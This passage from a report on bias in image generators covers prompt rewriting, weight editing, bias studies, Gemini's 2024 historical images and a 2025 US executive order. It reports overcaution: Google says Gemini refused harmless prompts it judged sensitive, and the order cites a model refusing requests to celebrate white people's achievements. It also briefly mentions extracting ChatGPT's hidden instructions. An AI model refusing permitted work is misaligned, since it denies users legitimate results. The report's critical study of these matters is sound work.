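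The editing times for TIME and Unified Concept Editing don't include most of the work, which is generating and classifying images to find the right strength for the edit. This may be why Li and colleagues describe Unified Concept Editing as slow to train, even though each update takes less than a minute.

All six methods require access to the model's internals, so someone using a commercial generator through an app can't apply them. With an open model, anyone who runs the sampling program can add or remove Fair Diffusion or EAM. An edit to the weights is harder to avoid because it comes with the downloaded model, although later fine-tuning can weaken it.

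### Religion

None of these studies tried to correct a religious bias. Friedrich and colleagues did find one in CLIP, whose embeddings placed pictures of Arab-Muslim people closer to unpleasant images than they placed pictures of other people (effect size 1.18). This agrees with Krojer and colleagues' results, but Friedrich and colleagues' test used only ten pictures per group and treated "Arab-Muslim" as an ethnicity. Sambandham and Schön left Middle Eastern people out of their racial categories because FairFace often labelled them as Indian.

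The closest test of a religious edit is an experiment on deleting objects. Gandikota and colleagues removed "church" from Stable Diffusion, and the share of images for that word that a classifier recognised as churches fell from 73.8% to 8.4%. Recognition of nine other objects, such as parachutes and golf balls, did not fall. An edit to the weights can therefore change how a model draws a religious building, but the researchers didn't check the effect on mosques and temples, or on neutral prompts such as "a place of worship". In principle, they could use their repeated edits to aim for a chosen mix of religious buildings, if a classifier could tell the types apart.

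For images of people, the audit of depiction bias may be more useful than a headcount because it doesn't require a target share for each religion. Researchers could replace "man" and "woman" with "Christian" and "Muslim" and compare how often each engineer is shown working. They would have to exclude headscarves and crosses from the comparison, as Chakraborty and colleagues excluded beards and make-up.

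## Rewriting the prompt, and the dispute over what to aim for

Companies that run commercial image generators often correct bias by rewriting the prompt before it reaches the image model. If a prompt mentions a person without stating gender or ethnicity, a program adds words for one or both. "A firefighter" might become "a female firefighter" for one user and "a Black male firefighter" for the next. The model's weights stay the same, so the company can add or remove the rule at any time.

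In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique intended to make DALL-E 2's images of people reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. It applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates, so this could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. It also didn't explain how the technique worked.

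Users soon suspected that OpenAI was changing their prompts. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026), an article critical of such changes, describes a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum that same month. A user making a storyboard found that the characters' ethnicity changed from one picture to the next.

In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) used DALL-E 2 through its API, the connection for software developers, and got almost no women in images of chief executives and computer programmers. Prompt rewriting therefore either wasn't applied to every way of accessing the model or didn't work for every job.

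### ChatGPT as the rewriter

OpenAI built prompt rewriting into DALL-E 3, released in 2023. ChatGPT expands a short request into a more detailed prompt and sends that to the image model. In an early trial, images of people had mostly shown young white women, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions to specify more diverse people when the request left this open.

OpenAI also tested a second rewriting step, in which another language model revises ChatGPT's prompt. The company scored each set-up on how closely the results matched its idea of good behaviour. The scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other.

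| ChatGPT's instructions | No second step | Second step by GPT-4 | Second step by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched DALL-E 3 with the tuned instructions but without the second step, partly because that step would have slowed the product. The tuning improved the score by only 3 to 6 points and the second step by 10 to 13, so the public got a much weaker correction than OpenAI had available.

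OpenAI acknowledges that rewriting can change the meaning of a prompt and introduce biases of its own. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human features to nonhuman things. A word describing one person can also affect how another is depicted. When a prompt described a woman playing the violin beside an Asian guitarist, DALL-E 3 tended to make the violinist Asian too. Replacing "Asian" with "African" didn't have this effect.

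Popular AI describes a similar complaint from January 2024. A developer had asked for an image of a child named Kate making pizza with friends, and the rewritten prompt described the children as Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern. The article also cites Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben, who discussed instructions that Leben had extracted from ChatGPT in December 2023. Under those instructions, ChatGPT had to specify people's gender and ancestry, and give different ancestries "EQUAL probability". The rule was gone from the instructions a month later.

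Developers who use OpenAI's API can read the rewritten prompt in a field called "revised_prompt". This field shows what the rewriter added to one request, but not the rule for adding it.

Rewriting can also make the images less useful. Popular AI cites a study in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target images. Automatic prompt rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2. The study was about rewriting in general, so it doesn't show how much adding demographic words makes images less useful.

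### How well models follow the added words

Rewriting a prompt works only if the image model follows the new words. Naik and Nushi tested this by putting "male" or "female" before occupations and generating 250 images per prompt with DALL-E 2 and an early version of Stable Diffusion. They labelled the results with FairFace. DALL-E 2's images mostly matched the requested gender, although about 5% of those for "male childcare workers" showed women. Stable Diffusion's images showed the wrong gender much more often for some jobs.

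| Prompt for Stable Diffusion | Images showing the other gender |
|---|---|
| Male administrative assistant | 60% |
| Male receptionist | 53% |
| Male housekeeper | 25% |
| Female police officer | 24% |
| Female roofer | 19% |
| Male paralegal | 18% |

Suppose a rewriter adds "female" to a proportion $q$ of the prompts for a job and "male" to the rest. If $a$ is the share of women in images for the "female" prompt and $b$ is their share for the "male" prompt, the overall share of women is:

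$$qa + (1 - q)b$$

For administrative assistants, $b$ is 0.60. If the "female" prompt always produced a woman, adding each word half the time would give 80% women. Even adding "male" every time would still give 60% women, so no choice of $q$ could produce an even split.

These are some of the worst cases, and FairFace's mistakes may explain part of the failure. When Orgad and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 1.4 for a man in a given profession, they got one 94% of the time, so a rewriter can probably control how many men and women appear fairly well for most jobs.

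Rewriting the prompt may lower image quality, though. Naik and Nushi compared generated images with search results for the same prompt, using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the average and spread of visual features in two sets of images. The generated images were generally further from the search results when the prompt asked for the gender the model drew less often. DALL-E 2's female announcers, for example, looked alike and were mostly East Asian. Naik and Nushi suspect this lack of variety explains much of the worse score, so the individual pictures may not have looked worse.

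The position of the added word matters too. *Can Prompt Modifiers Control Bias?* (Shin, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 base prompts with added words on Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly. It measured how far the results were from full compliance, with 0 meaning that every image matches the request. Putting the added word first, as in "female American football player", reduced the average from 0.65 to 0.26 in Stable Diffusion, from 0.56 to 0.36 in Firefly and from 0.51 to 0.41 in DALL-E 3.

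Some of the prompts concerned religious roles. Adding "woman" to "pastor" changed the results in all three models, whatever the word order. The results for "monk" were harder to change.

| Model | Women, "monk" | Asian people, "monk" | Black people, "monk who is black" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0 of 36 | 35 of 36 | 3 of 53 |
| Firefly | 24 of 52 | 5 of 52 | 26 of 52 |

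Firefly seems to have a built-in correction, and its images of monks show how one can go wrong. Almost half of the monks are women, which changes the meaning of the word, since a woman in a monastic order is usually called a nun in English. Shin and colleagues counted race but not religion, so it isn't clear whether the correction also replaced Buddhist monks with Christian ones.

The samples are small, and the researchers labelled the images themselves. They requested DALL-E 3's images in grids through ChatGPT, which rewrote the prompts, so those results reflect the whole product rather than the image model. Men made up 9 of the 80 nurses generated by DALL-E 3, 20 of the 52 by Firefly and none of the 50 by Stable Diffusion.

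### Two people in one picture

A product that looks balanced when it draws one person can still produce stereotypes when it draws two people together. In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, Wan and Chang (2025) asked DALL-E 3 for pictures of two people, one in a job stereotyped as male and the other in a job stereotyped as female. They used every pairing of 20 jobs of each kind, in both left-right orders, for a total of 800 prompts. They report that over 74% of the images showed gender bias.

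Other prompts paired a senior and a junior role in the same field, such as an accounting manager and an assistant. For these, Wan and Chang generated 216 images. Three people labelled each person's apparent gender, and they agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between several raters, was about 0.9). The stereotype score compares the number of people who match the stereotype with the number who don't:

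$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{n_{\text{match}} - n_{\text{other}}}{n_{\text{match}} + n_{\text{other}}}$$

A score of 100 means that everyone matches, and 0 means that half do. The last row for each test uses the researchers' correction, FairCritic.

| Test | Female-stereotyped roles | Male-stereotyped roles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, one person | 50 | −30 | 10 |
| Jobs, two people | 45 | 50 | 47 |
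| Jobs, two people, FairCritic | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| Seniority, one person | 37 | −28 | 5 |
| Seniority, two people | 18 | 20 | 19 |
| Seniority, two people, FairCritic | 11 | −2 | 5 |

The results for single people lean strongly towards women, which the average of 10 does not show. Converted into shares, the scores mean women made up 75% of the people in female-stereotyped jobs and 65% in male-stereotyped ones. This agrees with Hammad and Sowah's results for DALL-E 3.

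In the pictures of two people, the share of women stayed at about 73% in the female-stereotyped jobs but fell to 25% in the male-stereotyped ones. About half of the people were women, so the model seems to have drawn one man and one woman in most pictures and given each the job stereotyped for their gender. A rewriter that chose each person's gender independently would have prevented this if the model had followed the rewriter's instructions.

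The score is easier to interpret than the share of biased images. If a coin toss decided each person's gender, at least one of the two people would match the stereotype in 75% of images, and both would match in 25%. A score of 47 means that about 74% of the people matched, which is clearly biased compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

Wan and Chang first tried adding a sentence to the prompt saying that anyone could have either job regardless of gender. For the ten most biased jobs, the score fell from 92 to 26. For seniority, it fell from 19 to −11, which they describe as overshooting into the opposite stereotype. That description may be too strong. If they used 216 images again and most showed one man and one woman, the margin of error would be about 13 points, so the true score could be zero.

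FairCritic bases its additions to a prompt on the images the prompt produces. DALL-E 3 makes several images, and a version of GPT-4 that can read images checks them for bias. If it finds any, GPT-4 writes advice, such as to vary who has which role. The system adds this advice to the prompt and generates new images. Wan and Chang allowed only one round of feedback, which lowered the average for jobs from 47 to 2.

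The researchers call this near-perfect fairness, but opposite skews can cancel out in a signed average. FairCritic also requires a batch of images that the user never sees, which makes it more expensive than a fixed sentence. They tested it only on DALL-E 3, because the version of Stable Diffusion they tried usually failed to draw two people as requested.

### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024, Google's Gemini app drew Vikings and German soldiers of the Second World War as people of colour, as Gizmodo later recalled. Google stopped the app from generating people three weeks after launching the feature. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to avoid problems seen in earlier image generators, including violent or sexual images and pictures of real people. With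 users all over the world, Google also expected that someone who asked for football players or a person walking a dog might want to see a range of people.

Raghavan named two errors. The tuning didn't allow for prompts that clearly should not produce a range of people, such as those that specify an ethnicity or a historical setting. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan said Google hadn't wanted Gemini to refuse to show any particular group.

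Google first switched off the generation of images of people. Raghavan promised to improve the feature significantly and test it extensively before turning it back on. In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai promised updated product guidelines, a better launch process, and more evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures.

Raghavan doesn't say whether "tuning" meant further training, hidden instructions or rewritten prompts, or what mix of people Google was aiming for. With any of these methods, the system has to distinguish "a soldier" from "a German soldier in 1943", and a rule that only checks whether the prompt mentions ethnicity would treat them alike.

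In Balestri's later test, a newer Gemini model drew almost only women for "a person", rather than the range that Raghavan described. Adobe has received complaints similar to Google's. Popular AI cites a Firefly user who reported in September 2025 that the program mixed ethnicities in historical illustrations despite explicit instructions.

### What OpenAI has disclosed since 2025

OpenAI published detailed figures in March 2025, when it replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT with an image generator built into its language model GPT-4o. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the two image generators on neutral prompts. The second row of this table is based on 20 images per prompt.

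| Measure | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men, prompts for one person | 86% | 79% |
| One-person prompts that produced both men and women | 35% | 46% |
| Gender entropy, prompts for one person | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Men, prompts for groups | 61% | 56% |
| Matches on prompts with one expected answer | 92% | 97% |

GPT-4o did better on every measure, but more than half of the one-person prompts still produced only one gender in 20 attempts. If both genders were equally likely, that would almost never happen. An entropy of 0.27 corresponds to about 95% of one gender and 5% of the other.

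The 86% figure for DALL-E 3 is hard to reconcile with two studies, one by Wan and Chang and one by Hammad and Sowah, that found mostly women. The prompts differ, and OpenAI gives only a few examples of its own. OpenAI may also have changed ChatGPT's instructions between the tests, as Conitzer and Leben's account suggests it did at least once.

The last row of the table is about the kind of error that Gemini made. It covers prompts such as "The founding fathers", for which OpenAI expects the same ethnicity and gender every time. When the user specifies a different ethnicity or gender, OpenAI wants the model to comply even if the result is historically inaccurate.

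OpenAI said it planned to add more diverse examples to the later stages of training. The section on bias doesn't mention rewriting prompts and gives no figures on religion.

OpenAI's later system cards for its image models contain less about bias. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* report how often the safeguards stop images that break company policy. Neither gives the share of men and women for neutral prompts, a target for that share, or a rule for adding gender or ethnicity. In the Images 2.5 card's test category that includes religious figures and religious satire, 1.64% of the hostile prompts led to a prohibited image in the larger of the two models. This figure does not measure which religions appear in ordinary images or how the model depicts them.

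Images 2.6 followed in November 2026. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page describes its system card as covering capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and the marking of images as AI-made. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. At that volume, any skew in demographic defaults affects a very large number of pictures, but OpenAI published far more about those defaults in March 2025 than in the Images 2.0 and 2.5 cards.

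### What a neutral prompt should produce

Part of this dispute is over which reference distribution to use when measuring bias, but a company that rewrites prompts also has to choose one for its users. The five competing standards are what the user specified, historical accuracy, equal shares for each group, each group's share of the workforce, and each group's share of the world's population.

The argument for relying on users to specify who appears in a picture is that only they know what it is for. A teacher can ask for female engineers on a careers poster, a novelist can ask for a female pope, and neither has to accept a company's view of fairness. OpenAI and Google both say that their models should follow such requests. But the skews in this report mostly come from prompts that leave gender open, where the model still has to draw someone. A person who asks for one surgeon and gets a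 man may have no reason to object, even if everyone else gets a man too. Specifying also fails when the model ignores the added word, as Stable Diffusion did with the Black monk.

Historical accuracy matters most when a prompt refers to a known group. The American Founding Fathers were white men, and a picture that shows otherwise could mislead a child in a history lesson. However, few prompts have one right answer. History doesn't determine the gender of "a happy person", and the evidence for "a medieval healer" is patchy. OpenAI's test also includes "A stereotypical Indian person" and counts a uniform result as correct, so a model can score well by reproducing a stereotype on request.

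These two standards leave most neutral prompts undecided, and the other three offer defaults for them.

Equal shares avoid making one gender the normal one for a job, and they require no statistics. Wan and Chang define a fair model as one that produces equal shares. The experiment by AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki also suggests that balanced pictures can weaken people's belief that a job belongs to men. The main objection is that balanced pictures can misinform. Most US nurses are women, so someone who saw equal numbers of male and female nurses might get a false idea of the profession. With more than two groups, the result also depends on how the groups are divided. If a rewriter gives each of five ancestries the same probability, dividing "Asian" into three entries raises the share of Asian people from 20% to 43%.

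Matching workforce shares would portray each profession more accurately and still correct the worst exaggerations, such as the near-absence of women among the generated judges in Bloomberg's audit. Naik and Nushi use workforce figures for comparison but warn that matching them doesn't make a model fair, because the real distribution also reflects bias. A match shows only that the model adds no further bias. US figures are also a poor guide for users in other countries, and many neutral prompts, such as "a friend", don't mention a job.

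In 2022, OpenAI chose the world's population as its standard. This suits a product with users in every country, since it doesn't treat any one country as the norm. For gender, the standard is almost the same as equal shares. Shin and colleagues give the example of "pastor", where the expected share of men could be 50% under equal shares, 50.4% based on the world's population, or 80% based on actual pastors. For religion, world population and equal shares differ more, because some faiths have far more members than others.

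A worldwide mix may look wrong everywhere. OpenAI conceded in the DALL-E 3 card that its choices might not match the population of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region". By 2025, it aimed to eventually adapt the results to the user's location. That would make a street scene in Nairobi or Osaka more realistic, but it could also repeat local inequalities and national clichés, such as the Pakistani flags in Hammad and Sowah's pictures of politicians.

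The best default probably depends on how the image will be used. Workforce shares make sense for an article about who works in nursing, and equal shares make sense for a poster encouraging children to consider nursing. A company that uses one default for both could at least publish what that default is.

The published rules barely cover religion. OpenAI's 2022 technique covered race and gender, and the instructions that Leben extracted covered gender and ancestry. Researchers have tried a corrective sentence for prompts that link religion with terrorism, but that doesn't set a target for ordinary prompts.

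### The US order on "woke AI"

The dispute reached US government policy in July 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order criticises "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) in AI, and its definition of DEI includes the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs".

Two of the order's three examples concern images. In one, a model, apparently Gemini, changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. In the other, a model refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but accepted the same request for other races. The order attributes the historical pictures to training that put DEI before accuracy. Google also says an attempt to show a range of people caused them, but describes the result as a tuning mistake.

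The binding rules are narrower than these examples suggest. They apply to federal agencies' purchases of large language models, not to products sold to the public. Agencies may buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. The order leaves to later guidance how agencies should decide whether to apply these principles to other kinds of AI model.

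The order therefore doesn't ban diversity rules in image generators or specify who should appear when a user asks for "a doctor". It also doesn't mention religious bias. How it applies to products such as ChatGPT is less clear, because in those a language model rewrites the prompt or makes the image itself. A company might satisfy the neutrality rule by disclosing its instructions, since the order requires officials to let vendors comply by publishing system prompts, specifications or evaluations.

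Gizmodo criticised the order for ignoring the biases against people of colour that many models show. The order also overlooks gender bias. If a model draws only men for "a CEO" because of its web data, the neutrality rule might not apply, since the bias may not come from an intentional judgement. A deliberate correction that adds women could break the rule if officials considered it ideological and the company kept it hidden.
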